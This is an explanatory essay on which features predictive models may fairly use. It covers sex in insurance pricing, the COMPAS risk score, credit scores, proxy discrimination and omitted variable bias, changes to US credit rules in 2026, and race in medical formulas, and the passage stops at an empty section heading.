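Some people objected to Ofqual's formula because it ignored whether a school was improving. More often, people object to a feature that a model does use. Dropping a feature does little harm if it doesn't help to predict the outcome. The decision is harder when the feature does help, and people give several reasons for barring such features. The feature may be a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The person may have no control over it. It may have no causal link to the outcome, or it may be private, badly recorded or a product of past injustice. Using it may also stigmatise people or change how they behave.

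Several of these reasons often apply to the same feature, but they lead to different rules. Someone who objects to pricing car insurance by sex because drivers can't choose their sex should also object to pricing it by age, while someone who objects because women have faced a long history of discrimination need not object to pricing by age.

### Why predictive power counts

Companies usually defend a feature by showing that it predicts something they may legitimately care about. After the press attacked American Express for setting credit limits based on where customers shopped, a spokesperson answered, "it's purely math". The sociologist Barbara Kiviat recounts this in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate* (2021) and describes predictive power as a moral justification, though a thin one.

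The justification is better than the spokesperson made it sound. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers often brake hard and cost it $900 a year each, while the other half brake gently and cost $500. If the insurer can't use data on braking, it has to charge everyone $700, and each gentle driver pays $200 a year towards other people's accidents. Leaving a useful feature out of a model used at bail hearings may mean jailing someone who would have come back to court. A ban harms particular people, and whoever proposes one should be able to tell them why.

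The same argument once supported charging people by race. *Why 'big data' will force insurance companies to think hard about race*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, notes that insurers commonly used race in the fairly recent past, especially for life insurance. Most people would now reject this even if race still helped predict how long customers live, so predictive power alone can't justify using a feature.

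### Sex in insurance and in sentencing

A 2004 European Union directive required member states to stop insurers from charging men and women different prices on new contracts after December 2007. An exemption in Article 5(2) let governments permit differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the law.

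An advocate general may give the EU's Court of Justice an independent opinion before it rules. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Kokott (2010) advised the court to strike out the exemption, although every government and EU institution in the case wanted to keep it. She argued that people cannot influence their sex or their race. She thought it would plainly be wrong to vary the price of health insurance by skin colour because the risk of skin cancer varies with it, and she saw no reason to protect people less against discrimination by sex.

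Kokott also argued that a statistical link was not enough. Women live longer than men on average, but a person's lifespan also depends heavily on work, diet, drugs and exercise. An insurer that charges by sex uses sex as a substitute for these facts because they are harder to record. Kokott did not accept convenience or the prospect of higher premiums for some customers as an excuse.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, replied that insurers work by sorting risks into statistical categories. If men and women present different risks, charging them the same price treats different situations alike. Another difficulty with Kokott's argument is that people have no influence over their age either, and life insurers depend on it. Kokott distinguishes age because it changes naturally over time, but that is a different reason from lack of control. An insurer that replaced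 sex with questions about drinking and exercise would also ask for more private information, which customers could more easily lie about.

In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, decided in March 2011, the court reached Kokott's result on narrower grounds. The directive's purpose was to have the same prices for both sexes, so it was based on the premise that men and women were in comparable situations. An exemption with no end date worked against that purpose and was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the court declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

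Five years after that ruling, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted sex as a feature in a risk score used at criminal sentencing. In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a judge's use of the score, COMPAS, denied him due process, partly because it took sex into account. The court answered that including sex made the score more accurate, which served defendants as well as the courts, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in choosing the sentence. Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, so the ruling leaves open whether using sex in this way violates that constitutional guarantee.

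Kokott thought an average difference between men and women could not justify treating them differently, while the Wisconsin court treated such a difference as a reason to include sex. The different settings may partly explain the disagreement. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex will tend to overstate women's risk, and a woman could spend longer in prison because of it. But the court's argument from accuracy would equally support using race wherever it improved predictions. Anyone who accepts sex and rejects race needs a further reason, such as how courts have historically treated Black defendants.

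### Credit scores and bad luck

American car insurers charge many drivers more if they have low credit scores. A Russell Sage Foundation fellowship page, *Barbara Kiviat*, describes the dispute over this practice as a 30-year battle. Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) examines how policymakers argued about it. Evidence that the scores predicted insurance claims did not satisfy them. According to Kiviat's later summary of the findings, they also wanted a causal explanation they found acceptable and assurance that the scores did not group together people who deserved different treatment.

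Their concern with why credit scores predict claims is understandable. Suppose people who pay their bills on time also tend to be careful drivers. A credit score then gives some information about how a person drives. Now suppose instead that the scores predict claims because people who are short of money claim for a dented door, while richer drivers pay for the repair themselves. The prediction is just as accurate and the claims cost the insurer just as much, but the higher price for people with low scores looks more like a charge for being poor.

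A good reply to the demand for a causal link is that a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. A fever doesn't cause a urinary infection, but doctors are right to consider it when deciding whether to test a child for one. Requiring proof of causation would rule out many useful features, and the proof is often hard to get. The demand has some practical value, because a correlation that nobody can explain may disappear when circumstances change. It also seems to express a view about what people deserve, since policymakers wanted to know whether a low score reflected something a driver could fairly be blamed for.

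A driver may have a low credit score after years of reckless borrowing or after a spouse's long illness. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, policymakers tried to separate such cases by seeking exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child, so that insurers would not penalise people for the bad credit that followed. Such exceptions keep most of the score's predictive value, but someone has to decide which misfortunes qualify. A driver whose employer closed down may object that redundancy should qualify as well as bereavement.

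### Private facts and unreliable ones

The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they used heroin, cocaine, crack or meth as juveniles, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) connects objections to such questions with the law of evidence. American courts exclude evidence from illegal searches, even when it is true, and they require evidence to be reliable.

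Privacy is a reason to bar a feature no matter how well it predicts. The usual reply is that people can consent, as a careful driver may gladly let an insurer track the car in return for a discount, but one driver's consent can affect other drivers. If most careful drivers accept tracking, the insurer will start to assume that those who refuse are careless and charge them more. Because refusing then costs money, letting each driver choose may not protect privacy for long.

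Unreliability is still an objection to using a feature, though seemingly a weaker one, because training gives little weight to answers that are mostly noise. A defendant who admits to using drugs may get a higher risk score than one who uses them and lies, and the model's average accuracy does not remedy this for the honest defendant. Records may also be less reliable for some groups. American credit rules forbid lenders to consider whether an applicant has a telephone listing but let them consider whether there is a telephone in the applicant's home. Married couples' telephones were often listed under the husband's name, so the lack of a listing could mislead a lender about a wife who had a telephone at home.

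### Records of past injustice

The COMPAS questionnaire also includes a question about how many of a defendant's friends have ever been arrested. Arrest records partly reflect where the police look for crime, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. A defendant from a heavily policed street may have more friends who have been arrested than a defendant from elsewhere whose friends behave the same way. If the first defendant goes to jail because of this difference, unfair policing has led to a further injustice.

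Defenders of such features can answer that the effects of injustice are real. A pupil from a neglected school may be less prepared for a physics degree, and the course will be just as hard if the college ignores this. This defence is much stronger when the college uses the prediction to offer extra teaching than when it uses it to reject the pupil. Doctors face a similar question about race in clinical formulas, where the same adjustment can give a patient more or less care depending on the decision being made.

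The answer also assumes that the target is sound. Friends' arrests may predict a defendant's next arrest very well because the same policing affects both records. Testing the model against later arrests would make the biased feature look like a good one.

### Welfare records in a child-protection score

Since 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model to help its staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model gives a score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. In the first version, these included records of public benefits, jail, mental health care and addiction treatment.

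There is a good case for using these records. Staff may have only a few minutes to consider a worrying phone call and a long file, and the records can reveal a danger to a child that the caller never mentioned. Staff could already look up much of this information, but they might overlook it or use it inconsistently. A ban on benefit records would not necessarily help poor families. If families who receive benefits turn out to be safer than otherwise similar families who don't, training could give the feature a negative weight, which would lower recipients' scores.

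Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, argued in a 2018 book that the model amounted to poverty profiling. About a quarter of its features recorded the use of programmes for poor people. The county's data include families who get therapy through a public programme but not those who pay for it privately. The objection is partly that the records cover families unequally, and training a more accurate model on the same records would not fix that.

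The objection is also about stigma. If parents learn that the county treats benefits as a warning sign, even those with low scores may feel that it suspects them. A mother who needs treatment for addiction might also stay away from a public clinic because a record there could count against her, which would leave her child in more danger. The county could reply that staff without a model may hold the same suspicions about poor parents, and that nobody can inspect or correct their hunches.

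Sometimes the purpose of using a feature is to change behaviour. If an insurer charges for hard braking, drivers have a reason to brake gently, and some of them will avoid accidents. But a feature becomes a problem when people can improve their score by doing something useless or harmful. This conflicts with the argument about control, because the features that people can control seem fairer to use but are also the ones they can manipulate.

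### What respondents thought of ten COMPAS features

In September and October 2017, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire. They told respondents that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a program to help decide whom to release on bail, and that the program considered a particular feature. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that using the feature was fair. The table gives results for the 196 respondents recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For each feature, those of the 196 not shown as agreeing or disagreeing were neutral.

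| Feature | Example of what the questionnaire covers | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Seriousness of the charge | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | Parole violations | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Hard drugs as a juvenile | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | Trouble paying bills | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | Ability to sweet-talk people | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | Whether the hungry may steal | 40% | 51% |
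| Neighbourhood safety | Local crime | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | Friends' arrests | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Feeling left out | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | High-school grades | 21% | 71% |

Most respondents thought half of the features were unfair, though none was race or sex. The other 380 respondents, from a panel meant to resemble the US population, ranked the features similarly but agreed less with each other.

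Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties: how far it was reliable, relevant, private and open to change by choice, whether it could cause a defendant to break bail conditions, whether using it could cause a vicious cycle or harm legally protected groups, and whether membership of such a group could cause the feature. Relevance mattered most. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 71%. An extra point for causing defendants to break bail conditions would raise it only to about 56%, and an extra point for causing a vicious cycle would lower it to about 46%. The two properties concerned with protected groups had no significant effect, but they might have had one if the list of features had included race, sex or age.

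Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then used the eight ratings to predict whether each person would call a feature fair. A single formula was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. For the workers, guessing the majority's view of each feature would have been right about 72% of the time. The researchers concluded that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mostly about the properties of features, especially what causes what. They hope better data on causes could settle some of these disagreements.

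This may be too hopeful, because the formula depends heavily on whether people think a feature is "relevant for making this decision", which is not a purely factual question. Someone might accept that friends' arrests predict missed court dates and still call those arrests irrelevant because they think a court should judge defendants by their own conduct. The relevance ratings would then include some of the moral disagreement, and more data would not remove it.

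Kiviat's later survey helps to test this. A nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults rated 16 types of data for car insurance and 16 for lending. Respondents were told that companies had done statistical analysis and said each type helped to predict claims or missed repayments, but they still made strong moral distinctions. They largely agreed that some types were acceptable and others were not, but they often held strong, opposing views about the many types in between. Data about people's own actions, such as their web browsing, sometimes got ratings no better than race or sex, so having some control over a feature does not make it acceptable.

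In their written answers, respondents asked whether the data had a logical connection to the outcome and whether companies were grouping together people who differed morally. Policymakers had raised much the same concerns about credit scores. Some respondents may not have believed the companies' statistics, so the survey can't fully separate moral disagreement from doubts about the facts. There is little other research to compare it with. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, counted six studies of how people judge input features.

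### When age counts for and against a defendant

Age is among the strongest predictors of crime, and offending falls as people grow older. Using it seems less unfair than using race because everyone who lives long enough will have been both young and old. A bail judge who ignored age would probably jail more middle-aged defendants who posed little risk.

The law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin argued in 2018 that age causes a particular problem at sentencing. Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature and so less to blame, but youth also raises their predicted risk. Stevenson and Slobogin estimated that age accounted for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending.

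Suppose two men have the same charge and record, but one is 19 and the other is 45. The score labels the younger man high risk, mostly because of his age. The judge may take the label as evidence of a violent character and give him a longer sentence, without realising that it mostly reflects his youth, which would usually count in his favour. Stevenson and Slobogin want courts to learn how much of a score comes from age, so that judges can weigh both the higher risk and the lesser blame that come with youth. This seems better than a general ban. A bail judge deciding only whether a defendant will come back to court has less reason to consider blame, and can use age with less risk of this mistake.

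### What American credit law bars in 2026

As the Federal Reserve Board summarises it, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or who have exercised certain consumer rights in good faith. The list combines several grounds. Lack of control can't explain all of it, because people can change their religion or marital status.

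The detailed rules allow some uses of the listed features. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as long as it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones. A 22-year-old can therefore lose points for being young. A loan officer who decides without such a system may consider age only as it bears on some other fact, such as how soon an applicant will retire. The rules thus allow more use of age in statistical scoring than in individual judgement. For childbearing, however, lenders may not use statistics about how likely any category of people is to have children. In Kokott's terms, the rules accept a statistical link as a justification for using age but reject it for childbearing.

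Until 2026 the rules also recognised disparate impact, meaning a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its effects. A lender could break the law by using a feature that excluded one racial group much more than others without a legitimate business reason. The CFPB removed this test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, arguing that the Act does not provide for it. The agency had received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

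Lenders still may not use a neutral feature as a proxy for a protected trait if someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm a group. This test is easier to apply to a manager who adds postcodes to keep out Black applicants than to a training procedure that selects from hundreds of candidate features. The procedure may give weight to postcodes because they predict missed payments, and the resulting model may reject many more Black applicants without anyone intending it. Under the new federal rule, that would not be discrimination, even if the lender could have predicted repayment just as well from features with less effect on Black applicants.

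The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in October 2026 over its rollback of fair lending protections. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, Rouzer (2026) says that lenders reject mortgage applicants of colour more often than white applicants even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing claims of disparate impact, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. New Jersey, by contrast, has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are suing to block. They argue that the rule pushes them towards taking race into account, which federal law forbids, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association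 sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

Neither side's rule would exclude every feature that people in the surveys called unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a model may sort people into new groups that don't correlate with any protected characteristic, and that most discrimination law does not apply to such groups. A lender might find that people who shop late at night repay less often. If these people are no more likely than anyone else to belong to a protected group, the lender could charge a night-shift nurse more for a loan, and the nurse would have no claim under either rule.

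## Does removing a feature make a model fairer?

The simplest way to obey a ban on a feature is to delete it from the records before training. The model then gives the same prediction to any two people who differ only in that feature. But deleting it also changes the weights of the remaining features, some of which may become partial substitutes for it. A permitted feature that carries information about an excluded one is called a proxy feature.

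### How the other weights change

Suppose an outcome *y* depends on a permitted feature *x* and a protected characteristic *z*:

$$y=bx+gz$$

Suppose also that *x* and *z* are related. Leaving constants aside, $z=dx+r$, where *d* is the slope of *z* on *x* (how much *z* rises on average when *x* rises by one) and *r* is the part of *z* that *x* can't predict. Substituting this for *z* gives

$$y=bx+g(dx+r)=(b+gd)\,x+gr$$

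A model trained without *z* has no information about *r*, so it gives *x* a weight of *b* + *gd*. If *b* = 1, *g* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, the weight on *x* rises from 1 to 2.

In an invented example, half of an insurer's drivers own sports cars. A woman without a sports car costs the insurer $300 a year. Owning a sports car adds $100 to a driver's cost, and being a man adds $200. Men are 75% of sports-car owners and 25% of other drivers, so *d* is 0.5. If the insurer deletes sex from its records and retrains the model, the charge for owning a sports car rises from $100 to $200, because the car now also indicates that the driver is probably a man. A woman with a sports car then pays $550 though she costs $400, and a man without one pays $350 though he costs $500.

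Economists call this omitted variable bias. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces this view of proxies back at least to a Federal Trade Commission report, which warned that a feature could partly or wholly stand in for race, ethnicity or income. The bias can also hide a real effect. If *d* were −0.5, the weight on *x* would fall to zero, and sports cars would seem to have no effect on costs.

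### Training with the feature and predicting without it

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method that avoids this shift. The insurer trains the model with sex included, so the charge for a sports car stays at $100. When it sets prices, it enters the average value of sex for every customer. Half of its drivers are men, so everyone pays half of the $200. Owners of sports cars pay $500 and other drivers pay $400.

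| Method | Charge for a sports car | Average gap between men's and women's prices | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use both features | $100 | $250 | 0 |
| Delete sex | $200 | $100 | 7,500 |
| Train with sex, then use its average | $100 | $50 | 10,000 |
| Delete sex and sports cars | none | none | 17,500 |

The first error is zero only because nothing else affects costs in this example. Pope and Sydnor's method is less accurate than deleting sex alone, because the proxy information helped predict costs. It is more accurate than deleting both sex and sports cars, the comparison Pope and Sydnor stress. They illustrate the method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to select unemployed workers for help finding a job.

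The method leaves a gap of $50 because men own more sports cars, which cost more to insure. This may satisfy someone who objects only to charging people for their sex, but anyone who thinks men and women should pay the same on average will still object.

Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, found that nearly all commonly used algorithms include features correlated with race, and that the resulting proxy effects disadvantage Black defendants. In tests on data from New York City's pretrial system, two algorithms designed to eliminate these effects each substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

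A company can't use Pope and Sydnor's method unless it has records of the characteristic it wants to neutralise. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list several possible legal remedies for proxy discrimination, including requiring firms to record which protected groups their customers belong to and to use models that, like Pope and Sydnor's, isolate the predictive power of the other features.

The method also works less well when a feature predicts the outcome differently for different groups. In *The Input Fallacy*, a law article about lending, Gillis (2022) imagines that the number of children a borrower has predicts default for white applicants but not for others. Averaging over race would then give this feature an intermediate weight that is wrong for everyone.

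### When using group membership helps a group

Suppose a college predicts applicants' exam marks from the scores on their reference letters. For applicants in group A, the letter score equals the exam mark. Teachers under-rate applicants in group B by 5 points, so someone in group B with a letter score of 70 later gets 75 on the exam. At every letter score, a fifth of the applicants belong to group B.

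An applicant from group A with a letter score of 73 and one from group B with a score of 70 are competing for the last place. A model that cannot use group membership can only add the average correction, 1 point, to every score. It predicts 74 for the first applicant and 71 for the second, so the place goes to the weaker student. A model that uses group membership predicts 73 and 75. In this case, using the protected characteristic makes the predictions more accurate and helps the group that teachers under-rate.

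Gillis simulates a similar problem in lending. People with more ability default less, and ability is equally common in every racial group. The lender can't observe ability, only whether an applicant went to college. Because colleges have discriminated against minority applicants, the lack of a college education is weaker evidence of low ability for them. A model without race predicts more defaults among minority borrowers, and adding race narrows the gap.

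Discrimination can also make the group it harms look safer in the training records. Suppose judges release Black defendants only if they seem especially safe. The records of missed hearings cover only released defendants, so Black defendants in them will look safer than white defendants with similar files. Rambachan and colleagues report that, under quite general conditions, the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group in this way, the more an algorithm trained on the resulting records favours that group. The result holds only if judges noticed things that are missing from the files. It also suggests that the algorithm may underestimate the risk of the Black defendants whom judges jailed.

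*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) uses an empirical example from college admissions to argue against blinding models to race. It found that including race could increase both equity and efficiency. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) quotes the earlier paper's conclusion that blinding detracts from fairness across a wide range of methods and definitions of fairness.

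American colleges have had little room to act on this finding since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, but more recent evidence suggests that they may not always lose much by leaving race out. *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025) concludes that excluding race and ethnicity from predictions of first-year grades introduces no notable bias and may even make them fairer. The study comes from ACT, a testing company, and also favours simple models that use the company's own test scores. The two findings are still compatible, because adding race corrects little when test scores and school grades predict college grades in much the same way for every group.

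Adding a protected characteristic can also harm a disadvantaged group. In the insurance example, using sex raised the average price gap from $100 to $250. If the higher-cost group were a poor minority instead of men, its members would pay more under the same calculation. Gillis thinks the direction of the effect is hard to predict, and so warns against relying on exclusion to reduce disparities.

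### Controlling what goes into a mortgage model

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that lenders can make a model non-discriminatory by controlling its inputs. To test this, Gillis combined data on Boston-area mortgage applications with simulated defaults and trained a model on 2,000 borrowers, using more than 40 features but not race. Among another 2,000 borrowers, the model's median predicted risk was higher for minority applicants than for white ones.

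Gillis also removed proxies for race by deleting the ten features most strongly correlated with it, then retrained the model. The gap between the medians narrowed but did not disappear. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer features is less able to tell borrowers apart, so all its predictions move closer together. A combination of features may still be strongly related to race even if no single feature is.

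Gillis also tried to predict protected characteristics from the rest of the data. Given one borrower above the local median age and one below it, a model distinguished them correctly 84% of the time. For marital status, the figure was 90%. These results use real records, so they are stronger evidence than the results on default. Gillis simulated the defaults from lenders' decisions to reject applications, so any discrimination in those decisions may have affected the simulated defaults. Gillis warns against reading the default figures as observations of real borrowers.

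A model trained to predict default will not necessarily reconstruct every removed feature that the remaining ones could reveal. Race may help to predict default only because the lender has poor data on wealth. With better data on wealth, race would add less to the prediction. Age is different because it may affect a borrower's future income directly. As the lender gathers more data, the model may then find a substitute for age more easily, and a ban on using age itself would achieve less.

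Some scholars would go further and let lenders use only features from an approved list. Gillis found that a model limited to a few traditional features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, was less accurate than the full model. A traditional list can also keep people out of the credit market. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had records that a standard scoring model could not score. A lender that looked at their rent payments, for example, might approve some of them. In their earlier version of the simulation, Gillis and Spiess note that restricting features can widen the price gap between groups.

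Gillis would instead have regulators test outcomes by applying each lender's pricing rule to the same set of hypothetical borrowers and examining the prices. Regulators could do this before any real customer paid those prices, which was never possible with a human loan officer.

Comparing lending outcomes across groups seems more informative than inspecting a list of features, but it still leads to arguments about features. If the regulator compares all white borrowers with all Black borrowers, lenders will answer that the two groups differ in income. If it compares only similar borrowers, somebody has to decide which features make two borrowers similar. The regulator also needs a legal reason to object to a gap in outcomes. Under the federal credit rule that took effect in July 2026, unequal outcomes without discriminatory intent are no longer enough.

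### Extra features and a flawed target

The case for keeping features assumes that the model predicts the right outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel warned in 2024 that when the target is mismeasured, adding features can make decisions worse.

Suppose a court wants to detain the people most likely to reoffend but has records only of arrests. The police catch 80% of reoffenders in one neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and 40% in another. There are four groups of 100 people.

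| Criminal record | Neighbourhood | People who reoffend | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Heavily patrolled | 30 | 24 |
| Short | Heavily patrolled | 20 | 16 |
| Long | Lightly patrolled | 30 | 12 |
| Short | Lightly patrolled | 20 | 8 |

The court has room to detain 200 people. If the model uses only criminal records, it predicts an 18% chance of arrest for people with long records and 12% for people with short ones. The court detains everyone with a long record, 60 of whom would reoffend. If the model also uses neighbourhood, people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood have the highest predicted risks, whether their records are long or short. The court detains them instead, and only 50 of them would reoffend.

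The worse model would score higher in a test against arrest records, because the 200 people it selects have 40 arrests between them, compared with 36 for the 200 the simpler model selects. Rambachan and colleagues describe this as a central difficulty in judging models with flawed targets, since one model may appear better than another because it predicts the target's errors.

As with the hospital's cost predictions, someone who knew what share of offences the records miss in each neighbourhood could correct the predictions instead of deleting neighbourhood from the model. But police records don't show that share, so an official may have to choose between guessing it and deleting the feature. The choice depends on how much real offending varies between neighbourhoods. If it varied as much as policing does, deleting the feature would discard useful information. Deleting it would also do little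 good if past policing had already lengthened some people's criminal records.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied flawed targets and proxies together in experiments on seven datasets. They changed some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the data used to build the models, but tested the models on the original labels. They also made group membership easier to infer by adding a feature made of group membership plus random noise, or harder to infer by deleting the features that best predicted it.

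They found that combinations of biased labels and proxies could be far more harmful than having few members of the group in the training data, which gets more attention. This makes sense because a model can learn to repeat a bias against a group only if its features help to identify the group. However, the original labels were not necessarily sound. One dataset was COMPAS, which has the same problems as any record of reoffending that depends on the police.

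### Finding proxy features

A rule against proxies requires a way to identify them. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law article, notes that the definition of a racial proxy is not obvious. It could be any feature that correlates strongly with race, or only a feature that predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with race. Most features that lenders use could count as proxies under the first definition, but few would under the second. Even a postcode, the standard example of a proxy for race, may help predict default because house prices rise and fall differently in different areas.

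A third approach is to train the model with and without the protected characteristic and compare how much it relies on the suspected proxy. In the insurance example, the charge for a sports car falls from $200 to $100 when the insurer adds sex to the model, so the car was partly a proxy for sex. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* points out that this test can't show which of two features matters if they always have the same value. Both then predict the outcome equally well, even if only one causes it directly.

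Gillis discusses a proposal by Bartlett and colleagues to divide each feature into a part that predicts the target and a remainder, and to ban the feature if the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic. Gillis doubts that even traditional credit features would pass this test.

Other methods look beyond single features. Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to predict group membership from all the features together and use its accuracy to measure how strong the proxies are. This accounts for combinations of features, but it doesn't show whether the first model uses them. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search a finished model's calculation for parts that correlate closely with a protected characteristic.

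Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for features that reveal group membership for only a few people. Suppose a lender records which college each applicant attended. Most colleges reveal little about race, so the overall correlation may be weak, but almost everyone who attended one particular college may be Black. The test therefore looks for the value, or range of values, with the highest share of group members. It flags the feature if that share reaches

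$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants and *B* is the strength of evidence that counts as too revealing. A fixed limit of 95% for every group would give small groups little protection. For a group that makes up half of applicants, that limit corresponds to a *B* of 19, but for a group that makes up 3%, it corresponds to a *B* of about 614. Keeping *B* at 19 lowers the small group's limit to about 37%.

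Sharma would adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A long credit history may help predict repayment, for example, but it also reveals that an applicant is old. A lender could cap the recorded length so that histories of 25 and 45 years look the same. Sharma's more general method trains a second model to calculate a correction for each person from the other features. In tests on synthetic and public data, the adjusted features revealed less about group membership and still gave better predictions than deletion.

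Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company, though the paper presents its views as the author's own. Lenders stand to benefit from a method that lets them keep features they would otherwise have to drop. The organisation using the test also chooses *B*, with features already accepted in the industry, such as credit scores, as suggested reference points. A lender could therefore set *B* high enough to pass the features it wants. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could instead cap how strongly a feature may act as a proxy.

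Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations like those in the Boston data. Like the other tests, it requires information about group membership. Lenders often have to estimate an applicant's race from name and address, which makes the results less certain. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, another law article, warns that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the information for testing but leaving it out of the model.

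### Excluding a feature on principle

Someone can accept all of this and still want to exclude race or sex. A person may feel wronged by being judged on their race even if the judgement is accurate, and even if it works in their favour. On this view, a college or lender shows respect by refusing to treat race as evidence about an individual, whatever the effect on accuracy or average outcomes.

American constitutional law contains a similar principle. Starr (2023) writes in *Statistical Discrimination* that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let statistical generalisations about groups justify otherwise illegal discrimination against individuals. She also argues that courts and other institutions often ignore this principle, for example by adjusting assessments of intellectual capacity for the demographic background of defendants who face the death penalty.

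Someone might want a firm rule against adjusting scores by race because an adjustment can harm the person it is applied to. Suppose an assessor believes that IQ tests under-rate a defendant's racial group by 5 points and raises his score from 68 to 73. The reasoning is the same as in the reference-letter example, where the correction got an applicant into college. But the US Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities, so the higher score could contribute to the defendant's execution. A firm rule would prevent this without anyone having to work out whether each adjustment helps or harms.

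The principle doesn't settle which methods are acceptable. Deleting sex from the insurer's records satisfies it in form, but the higher price for sports cars still partly charges customers for probably being men. People who hold the principle might disagree about Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses customers' sex in training but never uses a customer's own sex to set the price. They would have to reject the correction to the reference letters, because it depends on the applicant's own group. The last place would then go to the applicant from group A instead of the stronger applicant from group B, because teachers under-rate group B.

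## What has medicine learned from taking race out of its formulas?

For decades, American doctors used formulas that gave Black and white patients different results for the same measurements, so they have tested many of these ideas in practice. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Researchers have revised at least eight algorithms since 2020 to leave race out, according to *From Recommendation to Reality*, by the physicians Vyas and Levy (2026).

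### How race got into the equations

Laboratories use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. Researchers developing a widely used equation in 1999 found that Black patients had more creatinine on average than other patients whose kidneys filtered equally well. They added a race term that raised the estimate for Black patients, and the 2009 version kept one. The usual explanation was a difference in muscle mass, but *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026) notes that this explanation rested on unverified assumptions.

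As in the reference-letter example, if creatinine makes Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are, correcting for race makes estimates of kidney function more accurate on average. But a higher estimate also makes a patient look healthier, which can delay specialist care or a transplant.

The 2013 heart equations estimated a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, mainly to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. They had one version for African American patients and another for everyone else. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the physician LaShyra Nolen recalls having to ask patients their race, or guess it, to get a result from the calculator.

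Race has a much longer history in lung testing. In the nineteenth century Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who defended slavery, measured how much air people could breathe out and claimed that Black people had a 20% "deficiency". The modern adjustment owes more to Rossiter and Weill's 1974 study of 244 asbestos workers, in which healthy Black workers had smaller lung volumes on average than white workers of the same age and height. They attributed the difference mostly to body build and suggested that social and economic factors might be unimportant.

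Laboratories that adjusted for race often lowered the lung volume they expected from Black patients by 12% and from Asian patients by 6%, as Ekström and Mannino (2022) describe in *Race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. But in a 1990 survey of 181 American and Canadian laboratories, 53% made no such correction. The main American and European lung societies began recommending race-specific equations only in 2005.

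### Why most societies removed race and two kept it

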